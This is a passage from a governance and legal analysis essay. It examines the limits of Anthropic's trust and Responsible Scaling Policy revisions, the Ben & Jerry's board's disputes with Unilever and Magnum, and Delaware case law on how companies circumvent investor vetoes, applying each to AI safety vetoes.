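If Mowshowitz is right, outside investors have lost much of their say over the trust, but the trustees may be no more secure. Founders who wanted to weaken the trust would now mainly have to persuade their own employees, rather than several groups of investors with different interests, as they did before the listing.

### Release decisions under the Responsible Scaling Policy

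Anthropic put its rules for deciding whether a model is safe to release in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), not in its charter. The RSP, which the company first published in September 2023, matches levels of dangerous capability with the safeguards the company should have in place against misuse of a model and theft of its weights.

Under the version of the policy that took effect in October 2024, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decided whether a model had crossed a capability threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough. They then had to share their decision with the board and the trust before going ahead. This gave the trustees notice of important release decisions, which the charter does not require, but no vote on them.

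Changing the policy was also fairly easy. The same two executives proposed a change, and the board approved it after consulting the trust. The board could go ahead even if the trustees objected. By comparison, a change to the charter needs a vote of stockholders as well as the board.

In May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic revised the security standard that its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards had to meet. Opus 4 was the first model for which it activated those safeguards. The revised standard no longer required protection against theft of model weights by employees who already had access to systems that process them. There was a sensible argument for the change, because stopping a skilled insider is very hard and the company had never been clear about how far it promised to do so. But the timing was bad, because a reader could reasonably suspect that Anthropic changed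 the standard after finding it could not meet the old one by launch day.

The February 2026 revision went much further. Earlier versions had committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place for a more dangerous model. The new version separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved some of the most demanding safeguards into the second group. Anthropic reasoned that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would take the lead. That may well be true, but the same reasoning applied in 2023, when the company promised to pause.

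Neither revision needed the trust's consent. If the charter had given the trustees the right to approve "any reduction in the safeguards that the RSP requires", Anthropic would have had to persuade them both times. It might have succeeded, since the case for each change was respectable. But the trustees could have asked for something in return, such as a fixed date for restoring the insider standard.

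The trust has indirect influence over the RSP now that it can elect most of the board, because directors who loosen the policy too far risk losing their seats. But directors may not feel this risk. The trustees would have to care enough about one paragraph of a security standard to remove a director over it, and most of the time they probably wouldn't, and would be right not to.

### What the trust has influenced so far

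The public record of the trust's work consists almost entirely of appointments. Anthropic says the trust selects directors and advises the board and management on the benefits and risks of AI, but outsiders usually can't see evidence of such advice.

In April 2026 Anthropic made a decision that looks like the kind the trust exists to encourage. It gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before such skills became widespread. The company gave up revenue by doing so. But it announced the restricted release a week before Narasimhan's appointment gave the trust's directors a majority, so they could not have imposed the decision on the rest of the board.

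On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay training by at least six weeks. At the time, the trust had the right to elect a majority of the board. The decision involved both compute and the security of model weights, which a veto over release would not have covered. It is not clear whether the trustees asked for the delay, approved it beforehand or learned of it only when it was announced.

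Amodei had been calling for slower AI development since September, so the simplest explanation is that management wanted the delay. The decision fits Mowshowitz's view that the S-1 understated the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. But he had also concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, and five weeks later it did, though only by a few weeks.

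Both cases are therefore weak evidence about the trust, because Anthropic's leaders already favoured caution. A safety power is needed most when the leaders want to go ahead, and no public case yet shows the trustees opposing them.

### Workable or weak

Fried and Reiter think that guardians who answer to nobody can harm both investors and the guardians' own cause. They consider Anthropic's arrangement better than OpenAI's, mainly because a supermajority of Anthropic's investors can end the trust (Fortune, 2026). On this view, trustees who know they can lose their power will use it sparingly and explain their decisions. Investors will then fund a company whose board they do not control, and the company can afford to do its safety work.

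This argument has some merit. In 2023, nobody could formally take away the power of OpenAI's directors, but they used it so badly that they lost it in practice within days. A trust that had to keep a large majority of stockholders from turning against it might have prepared its case better.

But the listing has weakened the argument. Fried and Reiter were writing about the terms before it, and the public has since bought billions of dollars' worth of shares with almost no say over the company, let alone the trust. The shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November, above the offer price of $83. These investors evidently did not need a kill switch of their own. They may have been content to leave control with the founders, who own a lot of stock and want it to be valuable, or they may have assumed that the trust would never make an expensive decision.

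Stein-Perlman's objection has changed too. He worried that the trust could not defy stockholders, but now its concern is the founders and staff. In November 2023 Altman, backed by almost all of OpenAI's employees, defeated directors who had the law on their side. If Mowshowitz's reading is correct, Anthropic has given much the same alliance a formal right to overrule the trustees. Under these terms, the trust could stand up to Amazon or a hedge fund quite easily, but it would struggle against a popular chief executive who wanted to release a model and had convinced the company that the trustees were wrong.

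The employees might also protect the trust. Many joined Anthropic because of its position on safety, so the founders cannot count on their votes to abolish a safeguard openly. But much would depend on how and when the change was proposed. Staff who would refuse to abolish the trust for blocking a dangerous model might agree to "modernise" it a few months later, particularly if the delayed release had reduced the value of their shares.

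## Ben and Jerry's independent board and Unilever

Unlike Anthropic's trustees, the independent board of Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream maker in Vermont, has openly fought the company's owner, in the press and in court. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to leave the brand's "social mission" to directors it did not choose. In 2021 those directors moved to stop ice cream sales in the West Bank. Unilever sold the Israeli business without their consent a year later, and by early 2026 all of them had lost or given up their seats. Judges in the resulting lawsuits have not yet decided what the social mission covers.

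### What the 2000 agreements gave each side

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in 1978 and used it to campaign as well as to sell ice cream. By 1999 its shares had fallen nearly 50% from their peak, which attracted potential buyers. According to the company's *Verified Complaint* (2022), Unilever lawyer Ronald Soiefer was instructed to help create a governance structure that would set Unilever's bid apart. Unilever offered $43.60 a share and signed a merger agreement. A shareholders' agreement later repeated the merger agreement's main governance terms.

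| Matter | Who decides | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| The social mission | The independent board has "primary responsibility" | Its objectives may evolve, but only consistently with the "historical" mission |
| The "essential integrity" of the brand | The board can prevent actions by the chief executive | Four areas only: new products, product standards, marketing content, and licensing or other use of the trademark |
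| Finance and operations, and anything not given to the board | Unilever | It must not prevent the board from fulfilling its obligations |
| Hiring and dismissing the chief executive | Unilever | It must first consult a committee of the board in good faith |
| Charitable giving | The board divides up the money | At least $1.1 million a year for at least ten years |
| Seats on the board | Independent directors fill nine of eleven, and Unilever two | Unilever may remove an independent director only if a majority of them ask in writing |

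The brand clause combines a list of four areas with a purpose standard. Anyone can check whether a proposal falls in one of the areas, but the board may block it only if a majority "reasonably determines" that it is inconsistent with the brand's integrity. The social mission clause has no such veto. It gives the board a responsibility and requires it to work with the chief executive.

Both sides could find support in the text for reading their own powers broadly. The chief executive's management is subject to the board's responsibilities, which favours the board, but the board has only the powers "expressly granted to it", which favours Unilever. *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (Van den Hoek, 2025), a note in a New York University law journal, points out that the agreements offered no guidance on resolving conflicts between the two.

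A licensing deal can easily fall under both Unilever's authority and the board's. Suppose a supermarket chain offers $30 million to put the Ben & Jerry's name on its own frozen desserts, made with cheaper ingredients. Unilever would claim the decision because the fee is a financial matter, but the board could refuse the deal to protect the brand because it uses the trademark. They cannot decide these issues separately, because the company either signs the licence or it doesn't. An AI company would have the same difficulty with a cloud partnership if its charter left "safety" to one body and "commercial terms" to another.

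### The Waterbury plant and two decades of private settlement

In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing the company's first factory, in Waterbury, Vermont. The decision was clearly operational and outside the four areas where the board can block the chief executive. The directors objected under the social mission instead, because they thought the closure would devastate the local economy, and Unilever dropped the plan.

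This account comes from the directors' own complaint, written 14 years later for a lawsuit. Unilever may have had other reasons, such as avoiding bad publicity in Vermont. But if the directors are right, they had more power in practice than they had in writing, because Unilever preferred to avoid a fight.

Other decisions fitted the text better. For example, in 2009 the company began a five-year plan to remove genetically modified ingredients, which changed its product standards. Fried and Reiter note that the directors several times considered suing Unilever. Even so, Matthew McCarthy, whom Unilever had appointed chief executive, said in January 2021 that the acquisition had been so successful partly because Unilever had learned from the founders, who had secured "a certain level of independence".

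### The Israeli licence

Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had made and sold Ben & Jerry's under licence since the late 1980s, including in the West Bank. The directors began receiving complaints about the West Bank sales as early as 2013. They appointed a committee in 2018, and in 2019 their chair, Anuradha Mittal, visited the region with McCarthy and other managers. In October 2020 the company and Zinger amended the licence to cover only the State of Israel, but he kept selling in the territories. Fried and Reiter think he had little choice, because Israeli law forbids companies to refuse sales based on location.

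In May 2021 the board decided that selling in the West Bank was inconsistent with the brand's integrity. On 19 July the company announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The directors say the vote was unanimous and included Unilever's appointee, Kevin Havelock, but Fried and Reiter write that the announcement went ahead over Unilever's objections. Both accounts may be true, since Havelock voted in May and may not have spoken for all of Unilever.

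The chief executive also had a sentence added to the announcement that promised the brand would stay in Israel through a different arrangement. The directors had not agreed to this and told NBC News that the statement did not reflect their position. They could stop the chief executive from doing certain things, but they had no staff of their own, and the people who ran the company's website worked for him.

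Fried and Reiter argue that the boycott fell outside the board's scope. In their view, the "historical" mission concerned sustainability, charity, support for nonprofits, and opposition to growth hormones and genetically modified ingredients. They add that the company's articles call the mission "nonpartisan", and that in 2000 Ben & Jerry's promised to help Unilever obtain the right to do business in Israel. That promise is good evidence that selling in Israel did not conflict with the mission when the parties signed.

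But their description of the mission seems too narrow. In 1990 Ben & Jerry's co-sponsored a full-page advertisement against the coming Gulf War, and the mission statement in its articles includes seeking "nonviolent ways to achieve peace and justice". The directors also did not have to rely on the social mission. The brand clause mentions licensing, which gave them a fairly strong claim to block a renewal, provided their view of the brand was reasonable.

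Unilever at first accepted the claim, acknowledging in a public statement that the brand and its board had the right to make decisions about the social mission. Zinger sued both companies, and in April 2022 Unilever argued in court that Ben & Jerry's would suffer clear harm if it were forced to grant a licence.

### The 2022 transfer and the injunction

Two months later Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him permanent rights to run the business in Israel and the territories. These included the Hebrew trademarks and the right to register Arabic ones, but not the English trademarks. According to the directors, Mittal learned of the plan on 23 June and asked to see the agreement, but never received it. Unilever announced the deal on 29 June.

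The board voted 5–2 to sue, with Unilever's two appointees against. The directors argued that the deal was a use of the trademark that needed their consent, and that Unilever had prevented them from fulfilling their obligations. Unilever could argue that the brand clause didn't apply, because it lets the board prevent "any action by the CEO" and the parent company, not the chief executive, had given Zinger the rights. So a veto that names one decision-maker may not bind a more senior one.

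The court did not decide that question. DiNapoli and Stempel (2022) reported for Reuters that Judge Andrew Carter refused an injunction on 22 August because Ben & Jerry's had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm. The company feared that Zinger's firm might market the ice cream with messages that contradicted its values. Carter called this a "hypothetical scenario involving several speculative steps", according to Food Dive. He also thought customers were unlikely to be confused, partly because the products would not carry the English trademarks.

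After finding no irreparable harm, Carter wrote that the court "does not consider its remaining arguments", as quoted in Legal Insurrection's *Court Denies Ben & Jerry’s Request to Stop Unilever’s Already-Consummated Sale*. He therefore left open whether the board's power covered the transfer. Van den Hoek writes that the court also doubted whether Ben & Jerry's would win the case, but the quoted text does not support this.

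Unilever and Ben & Jerry's had agreed in their merger agreement that any breach would cause irreparable damage and entitle Ben & Jerry's to an injunction, but the judge still wanted evidence of harm. A body trying to stop the release of an AI model could face the same demand, and evidence would be even harder to produce because the danger might depend on what millions of people later did with the model.

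### The settlement and the arbitration over donations

The two sides settled in December 2022. JTA's *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry’s Israel boycott* reports that the settlement ensured sales would continue across Israel and the West Bank, so Unilever prevailed on the decision that started the dispute.

The directors won money and broader wording in the settlement. According to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a court filing it made jointly with the former directors, the settlement required Unilever to "respect and acknowledge" the board's responsibilities. It also required the board's approval for decisions "implicating" the social mission or the brand's integrity. This power was wider than the one in the merger agreement because it went beyond four listed areas and actions by the chief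 executive. But the settlement used the same undefined terms, so the parties had more to disagree about.

Unilever also agreed to pay $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups. Mittal was to choose the groups after consulting Unilever, which could not "unreasonably" withhold its consent. In a later amendment, Unilever promised $2 million a year for at least ten years to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers or otherwise benefit them.

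In 2023 Mittal picked two organisations that, according to Fried and Reiter, supported the movement to boycott Israel. Unilever refused, and the two sides took the dispute to an arbitrator, who found in March 2024 that the refusal was "a reasonable decision by Unilever, based on objective evidence". Mittal chose two other groups that June, and Unilever refused those too. Her power to choose was much weaker than it looked, because Unilever could veto any choice to which it had a reasonable objection.

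The arbitrator issued the award quickly compared with the pace of the lawsuits. The arbitrator had to decide only whether Unilever had acted reasonably in refusing two named recipients, which did not require defining the social mission.

### Censorship claims and the chief executive

The independent directors sued again in November 2024, this time mainly over what the company could say. In December 2023 they and the managers had proposed a statement calling for a permanent ceasefire in Gaza. The directors allege that Unilever blocked it, along with three later statements about Gaza, and threatened to dismantle the board. They also allege that Peter ter Kulve, who ran Unilever's ice cream business, blocked a post for Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025. The post covered the minimum wage, health care, abortion and climate change, and the directors say he objected because it mentioned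 Trump.

The directors' case here was weaker under the 2000 text than it had been over the licence. The brand clause lets the board prevent marketing it dislikes, but does not clearly let it publish anything. To make the company speak, the directors had to rely on the vaguer social mission clause or on the settlement, which they say reaffirmed their authority over public statements on the mission. Unilever denied censoring the brand. It said it supported the company's advocacy, but that the mission had moved to "one-sided, highly controversial, and polarizing topics". Criticising a president by name also fits poorly with a "nonpartisan" mission, though the directors say the brand had criticised presidents' policies for years.

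The directors also claim that Unilever failed to consult them in good faith, as the agreement required, about replacing Dave Stever, the chief executive. They allege that ter Kulve told Stever in February 2024, "You need to fix your board." In March 2025 Unilever told the directors that it planned to replace Stever and gave them four days to respond. Unilever maintains that he resigned voluntarily.

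If the directors' account is accurate, Unilever got around the board's power without disputing its scope. The board had a say over products and marketing, but Unilever decided whether the person running both kept his job. Nobody at the company could cooperate fully with the board without worrying about what Unilever would think.

### Money and seats

The board also divided up the company's charitable contributions, most of which went to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation. The foundation says it received more than $68 million over 24 years. Early in 2025, during the lawsuit, Unilever demanded an audit, which the foundation says was the first in those 24 years. Unilever stopped the funding in June, saying that the trustees "have continued to resist basic oversight".

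The foundation calls the audit a pretext. It says the auditors found no wrongdoing and that Unilever has never handed over their report. But an owner that gives away about $5 million a year has a legitimate interest in where the money goes. In 2021 a watchdog group complained to the tax authorities about a $104,000 payment from the foundation to the Oakland Institute, a nonprofit that Mittal ran while she was a trustee. The 2000 agreement also gave the foundation little protection, since it promised contributions for only ten years, though the foundation disputes that its right to funding ended then.

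In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands into The Magnum Ice Cream Company, keeping just under 20% of the shares. Magnum had told investors that the spin-off would not change Ben & Jerry's governance. Within about ten days Ben & Jerry's had new bylaws that limited independent directors to nine years and counted the years they had already served. Mittal lost her seat immediately, and two other directors became ineligible to continue. Magnum also refused to seat Chris Miller, a former head of the company's social mission work whom the independent directors had chosen.

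The remaining independent directors had to sign Magnum's code of conduct. They resigned instead, which left only the owner's two appointees. A retroactive term limit also ended directors' tenures, although Soiefer, the lawyer who had worked on the original structure, had once said the board would last indefinitely: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock."

The former directors argue that Magnum removed them without the written request that the merger agreement requires, and merely called the removal a disqualification. They also say that most of the independent directors had served less than nine years, so the term limit alone cannot explain why all of them left. Magnum contends that it set eligibility rules through a lawful change to the bylaws, and that the directors had waived any objection. Magnum describes the changes as "wholly aligned with the merger agreement and standard corporate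 governance" in ARY News' *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*.

Term limits are common, and many investors would welcome them, but the owner introduced this one during a lawsuit and applied it to the people who were suing. A charter can guard against this by stating who is eligible to serve and requiring the veto holder's consent to any new condition.

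*Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026) reports that in late August 2026 the company named three new directors to the independent board and said it planned to replace the foundation. Cohen, the co-founder, said the company had appointed the directors improperly. A spokeswoman replied that they gave the company "the right governance as per the merger agreement". The new directors may prove independent, but this is a fairly clear case of capture because they were appointed by the company they are supposed to check.

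### The August 2026 ruling

On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims in the 2024 lawsuit and part of an eighth. *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism* (Stempel, 2026) reports that the dismissed claims mostly concerned how Ben & Jerry's operates. Castel found that the independent directors and the foundation had no right to sue on the company's behalf. He did not decide whether a ceasefire statement or a post about Trump belongs to the social mission.

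According to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (2026), Judge Castel acknowledged that the clauses giving the board authority were "in tension" with those limiting its power to sue. But the agreement listed all of the board's powers, and suing on the company's behalf was not one of them. The directors had argued that this reading would make their rights illusory, because only the owner could then enforce them against itself.

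That is a serious objection, but the drafters could have avoided the problem with one more sentence giving the directors the right to an injunction. Instead, they gave that right to Ben & Jerry's, whose only shareholder was Unilever. OpenAI's arrangement is better on this point because the nonprofit is a party to the contract that gives its safety committee an approval right. The nonprofit would still have to be willing to sue a company that most of its directors also help to run.

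Two sets of claims survived. The former directors can sue on their own behalf over payments they say Unilever missed under the settlement, including $2.5 million for charities and the money for almond farmers. They can also challenge Magnum's eligibility rules. The foundation had joined the case in March, as Marrow reported for Reuters. Magnum has now replaced Unilever as the main defendant.

Those claims were still pending in September 2026, as was Mittal's defamation suit in San Francisco against both companies. She accuses them of vilifying her for supporting Palestinian rights. Magnum accused her that month of being "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026).

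### Whether such guardians do too much or too little

Fried and Reiter use the term "Ben & Jerry's risk" for the danger that guardians will hurt both investors and their own mission. They argue that because goals such as benefiting society are open-ended, a company can't reward guardians for pursuing them well in the way it can pay managers according to profit. If investors can't replace the guardians either, nothing stops the guardians from acting rashly. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023, and they expect companies that appoint guardians in future to let a large majority of investors remove them, as Anthropic did.

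Fried and Reiter accept that harm to investors alone would not prove failure, because guardians exist partly to give up profit for the mission. But they argue that the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted, since Zinger, whose licence was about to expire, ended up owning the business. They suggest that the directors either misjudged the limits of their power or cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding.

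The criticism of the directors' tactics is fair. They announced their decision 17 months before the licence expired, which gave Unilever time to find a way around it. If Fried and Reiter are right about Israeli law, the directors could not leave the West Bank without also leaving Israel, and they had no agreed plan for that.

But Zinger got the business permanently because Unilever transferred it to him, not because of the boycott itself. If the board's veto had held, his licence would have ended in December 2022. The same events therefore fit a quite different conclusion, that the board had too little power to enforce its decision. Whether the board did too much depends on whether it should have known that Unilever would override it. Unilever's public statements in 2021 gave the board some reason to think that wouldn't happen.

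The financial harm is also hard to measure. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the announcement, and that its chief executive later resigned. They acknowledge that Unilever also released disappointing results in that period. According to the headline of one article they cite, the share price fell because of rising commodity prices. Another headline links the chief executive's departure to a "GSK debacle", a failed bid for part of a drug company. The boycott clearly did Unilever some harm. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell its securities, and New York's fund alone held $111 million of its stock. That is small for a company then worth about $150 billion, though the lawsuits and political attention must have taken up a lot of management time.

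Fried discloses that he worked as an expert witness in a related arbitration, but not which side hired him. The paper's characterisations, such as its account of the historical mission, are therefore worth checking against the documents. The paper cites court filings for most of its facts, and Fried's role in the arbitration is not a reason to dismiss its argument.

Scholars more commonly think that guardians do too little. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor whom Fried and Reiter quote, wrote in 2023 that even creative governance structures "will struggle to tame the profit motive". On this view, guardians give way because the company needs investors' money and the goodwill of founders, partners and staff who own shares. The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's did not give way on Gaza, but their owner could work around them through the chief executive, the funding and the bylaws. According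 to The Straits Times' *Ben & Jerry's co-founder says brand being 'destroyed' by Magnum* (2026), Cohen complained in June 2026 that Magnum was stopping the brand from criticising Trump, while Magnum said the brand remained a "bold voice for social justice".

The former directors' account supports neither view completely. They describe two decades in which they saved a factory and resisted cheaper ingredients, followed by a campaign to silence them. Their filings are advocacy, and many of the worst allegations, including the threats to Stever, remain untested. Still, for most of its existence the arrangement did what its designers wanted without ruining anyone. Fried and Reiter concede that guardians might work well indefinitely at some other firm. There are too few comparable companies to tell whether the disputes at Ben & Jerry's were bad luck or whether the company was fortunate to avoid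 them for so long.

Van den Hoek found that control over board seats had proved "surprisingly resilient", far more so than promises such as respect for the social mission. General veto rights and mission statements did little against an unwilling owner. When her note appeared in 2025, the independent directors still held their seats, even though Unilever had sold the Israeli business and was allegedly blocking their statements.

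The December 2025 bylaws removed much of the support for that finding, because seats that had lasted 25 years were lost within weeks. The August ruling partly restored that support. Most of the claims about the company's speech and operations failed because the directors could not bring them on its behalf, but the directors may still challenge the eligibility rules that removed them from their seats. The merger agreement is also much more precise about removing directors than about the social mission. A judge does not have to decide what the mission requires to determine whether a majority of the independent directors asked in writing for someone's removal.

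## How Delaware courts treat investor vetoes

Courts have rarely interpreted the powers of a mission guardian like the Ben & Jerry's board, and none has ruled on a safety veto at an AI company. But Delaware judges have interpreted investors' vetoes for decades, and OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. The judges usually enforce a veto only against actions its wording covers. If a company can reach the same result in a way the wording doesn't cover, they tend to allow it, even when the company did it that way to avoid asking for consent.

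Most of these vetoes belong to holders of preferred stock, which usually ranks ahead of common stock when a company pays dividends or winds up. Venture capital funds often buy preferred stock. Other stockholders can outvote them, so they negotiate vetoes called protective provisions. For example, the company may need their separate consent before it issues new shares that rank above theirs.

### Why judges read special rights narrowly

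Under section 151(a) of Delaware's corporation law, a company must state any special share rights in its charter. Applying this section, the state's supreme court holds that such rights must be "clearly expressed and will not be presumed". So a judge who isn't sure whether an investor has a veto will usually decide that it doesn't.

Delaware courts have sensible reasons to read investor vetoes narrowly. A veto lets a minority block what most stockholders want, and the other stockholders should be able to learn that from the charter. Most of these clauses are written by experienced lawyers, who could have asked for broader ones. Many charters also use similar wording, so a generous reading for one investor could create uncertainty about other companies' deals.

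Judges long called this approach "strict construction". In *Elliott Associates, LP v. Avatex Corp* (Veasey, 1998), the supreme court disapproved of the term but kept the rule. It also described an exception, under which a court should resolve an ambiguity in the investor's favour if it is hopeless, was created by the company's drafter, and could mislead a reasonable investor. Lower courts have kept using the old term, and the supreme court's disapproval of it has seldom helped investors.

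### Getting around a veto by merger

The best-known example of a narrow reading comes from Time's purchase of Warner Communications in 1989. A company controlled by Chris-Craft Industries held all of one series of Warner's preferred stock. Warner needed the consent of two-thirds of that series before it could "amend, alter or repeal" any part of its charter in a way that hurt the holders. Time bought about half of Warner's common stock for cash and then planned to merge a subsidiary into Warner. The merger would turn Chris-Craft's shares into preferred stock in Time.

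In *Warner Commun. v. Chris-Craft Industries* (Allen, 1989), the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, decided that Chris-Craft had no separate vote on the merger of Time and Warner. For the purposes of the ruling, the two companies accepted that the share swap would hurt Chris-Craft, and the merger would also change Warner's charter. But Chancellor Allen reasoned that the harm came from the merger converting the shares, and that the charter change was only an administrative follow-up.

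Chris-Craft also relied on a clause about changes to preferred stockholders' rights. The clause closely resembled the part of the corporation law on charter amendments, which gives no vote on mergers. Elsewhere in the document, the drafters had given the holders a vote on certain mergers, though not this one. Allen concluded that the drafters would have mentioned mergers in the other clauses if they had meant those clauses to cover them. He admitted that his reading left one clause almost redundant.

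The decision rests on a doctrine called independent legal significance. If a company follows the legal steps for a merger, a court won't ask whether it also met the requirements for a charter amendment that would have produced the same result. The doctrine makes deals predictable, but it gives a company's lawyers a reason to look for another legal way to do a deal whenever a veto blocks the first.

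In April 1998, Avatex proposed a merger that would remove its preferred stockholders' special rights. It created an empty subsidiary called Xetava on 13 April and announced the next day that it would merge into Xetava, which would then take the Avatex name. The old charter, which contained the special rights, would cease to have any effect. In exchange, the preferred stockholders would receive about 73% of the new common stock. One group of them argued that this was too little because the company was in such poor financial shape that all its value lay in the preferred stock.

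These holders also had a veto over any harmful "amendment, alteration or repeal" of the charter, but theirs added the words "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". The Court of Chancery followed *Warner* and found they had no vote, but the supreme court reversed.

Chief Justice Veasey's argument depended on the word "consolidation". In a consolidation, both companies disappear and a new one replaces them, so neither charter survives to be amended. If the veto covered only amendments to a surviving company's charter, as Avatex claimed, the word "consolidation" would have no effect. The drafters must therefore have meant the veto to cover at least some deals that eliminated the charter.

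The holders had suggested two other ways to distinguish their case from *Warner*, including that this merger had no business purpose beyond removing their rights, but Veasey relied on neither. He also told future drafters that a veto over charter amendments alone gives no vote on a merger, but that adding the six extra words gives a vote on a merger that hurts the holders and removes their charter rights. A drafter who wants a vote on every merger can ask for that too.

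A safety veto could disappear in the same way. Suppose a company's charter requires a trust's consent both to release a powerful model and to amend that rule. The company then merges into an empty subsidiary whose charter contains neither requirement. Following *Warner*, a court might well find that the trust had no vote on the merger and so has no veto after it. If the clause on amendments includes the words from *Avatex*, the trust can block the merger.

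### Two halves of one deal

Not all drafters learned from *Avatex*. In 2000, the venture capital firm Benchmark invested $25 million in Juniper Financial, a credit card business. A Canadian bank, CIBC, later invested $145 million and took control. By 2002 Juniper needed another $50 million, and only CIBC would provide it. The new terms would cut the early preferred stockholders' stake from about 29% to 7%, and their claim ahead of common stockholders in a liquidation from roughly $115 million to $15 million.

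Juniper's charter required those stockholders' consent before the company could "authorize or issue" shares ranking above theirs. Juniper considered amending the charter but realised that they could block the amendment, so it chose instead to merge with a subsidiary created for the purpose. The merger would authorise the new shares, and Juniper would sell them to CIBC soon afterwards.

In *Benchmark Capital Partners IV, L.P. v. Vague* (Noble, 2002), the Court of Chancery refused Benchmark an injunction the day before the merger was due. Vice Chancellor Noble called Benchmark's argument about authorisation "appealing and rational", but thought it would probably fail. The clause did not mention mergers, although the next one did, and Juniper had adopted its charter after the court in *Avatex* had told drafters what to write. The supreme court affirmed the decision in 2003.

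Noble found that the plain word "issue" in the veto covered the second half of the deal, because Juniper would issue the new shares in a separate step after the merger. He rejected Juniper's claim that "issue" meant something like "authorise". But CIBC had earlier negotiated a right to waive this veto, except where a waiver would "diminish or alter" the other holders' economic rights. Noble found the exception ambiguous and read it against Benchmark, which was relying on it.

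Benchmark therefore lost twice on the wording, but Noble's method could help a holder with a better-worded veto. If a company divides a forbidden action into several steps, it may still need the holder's consent for one of them.

### Acting through another company

Companies can also avoid a veto by having another company act for them. Sunstates Corporation's charter barred "the Corporation" from buying back its common stock while it owed dividends to preferred stockholders, and also restricted purchases of the preferred stock. Sunstates fell behind on the dividends in 1991. According to the plaintiffs, its subsidiaries then bought nearly 70% of the common stock and nearly 30% of the preferred.

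In *In Re Sunstates Corp. Shareholder Litigation* (Lamb, 2001), the preferred stockholders complained that a ban was worthless if a company could easily escape it by acting through subsidiaries. The Court of Chancery accepted that this might be the result, but ruled against them because the charter defined "the Corporation" as Sunstates, and the drafters could have added subsidiaries. As Vice Chancellor Lamb pointed out, a law professor had warned in 1954 that restrictions like this needed to name subsidiaries or companies could avoid them completely.

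The stockholders also argued that the subsidiaries had acted as Sunstates' agents. Lamb wrote that a court will disregard the separation between companies on this ground only when one is a sham that exists to commit fraud, and these subsidiaries had real businesses. The stockholders also relied on the duty of good faith implied in every contract. Lamb noted that courts had considered using that duty against a subsidiary created to evade a restriction, but these subsidiaries already existed. He added that the restriction would have been broader if it had included the words "directly or indirectly".

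Naming subsidiaries does not always solve the problem either. Fletcher International, a hedge fund, had to consent before ION Geophysical could let any subsidiary "issue or sell" its own securities to outsiders. ION agreed to form a joint venture with the Chinese company BGP. It created a subsidiary and took all its shares, and then ION itself sold 51% of them to BGP. Fletcher argued that ION had arranged the deal this way to avoid asking for consent, and ION let the court assume this was true.

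In *Fletcher International, Ltd. v. Ion Geophysical Corporation, et al* (Strine, 2011), the Court of Chancery dismissed Fletcher's claim because its veto covered sales by a subsidiary, and the seller was the parent. Strine, the judge, wrote that sophisticated parties who strike a clear bargain "must live with its terms". The joint venture company was brand new, which suggests that investors can't rely much on the possible exception Lamb described.

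Directors' duties don't reliably fill these gaps. *Preferred Stockholder Rights* (2011), an article in the Virginia Law & Business Review, describes a 2010 decision in which the Court of Chancery ruled that if a contract sets out preferred stockholders' rights in a particular situation, directors must honour those rights but need not do more. The court also ruled that directors should generally favour common stockholders when their interests conflict with those of preferred stockholders.

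OpenAI's directors are in a different position, because the mission-only rule bars them from considering shareholders' financial interests in safety decisions. If they used an affiliate to get around the safety committee to raise revenue, they could break that rule even if the committee's veto didn't apply.

### When a company ignores the veto

Fletcher had more success with another transaction. An ION subsidiary had issued a note convertible into shares, and nobody had asked Fletcher for consent. The Delaware Court of Chancery found in May 2010 that the note was a security and that ION had broken its promise. But the court had refused to stop the deal two months earlier. According to Richards, Layton & Finger's *Preferred Stockholder Consent Rights* (2010), it already thought a breach likely but decided that an injunction would do more harm than good.

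Fletcher was left with a claim for money. Potter Anderson's *Fletcher Int'l., Ltd. v. ION Geophysical Corp* explains that the court based the amount on what ION would have paid for Fletcher's consent. That is reasonable compensation for a hedge fund, which would probably have agreed for the right price. But a safety committee isn't supposed to sell its consent, and a payment would do nothing about a dangerous model already in use. The committee would need an injunction before the release.

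Noble wrote in *Benchmark* that managers cause irreparable harm when they deny stockholders the right to vote. That reasoning is more promising for a veto holder than the 2022 ruling against Ben & Jerry's, in which a federal judge in New York wanted evidence of the damage that would follow. But it might not help a committee with a contractual right of approval. In a 2008 case about a company called Aegis, the supreme court decided that a right to approve mergers was legally different from a stockholder's right to vote on them.

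*Preferred Stockholder Rights* recounts that, in the same case, a buyer wanted to take Aegis private but couldn't find the owner of some preferred shares with a right to approve any merger. The Court of Chancery told the buyer to publish notices in two European newspapers, and when nobody answered, it treated the owner as having approved. A trust or committee that let all its seats fall vacant might lose its veto in a similar way, though a judge would presumably be more reluctant to treat it as having approved if the company had caused the vacancies.

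Before granting an injunction, a court also weighs the harm the injunction would do to the company. Juniper said it would probably have to go into liquidation without CIBC's money, and an AI company that needed a release to secure its next funding round could make a similar claim. But in *Benchmark*, Noble quoted a principle that judges must also avoid risking greater harm to the public. Investors can seldom make much use of that principle, but a safety committee might if it had good test evidence that the release was dangerous.

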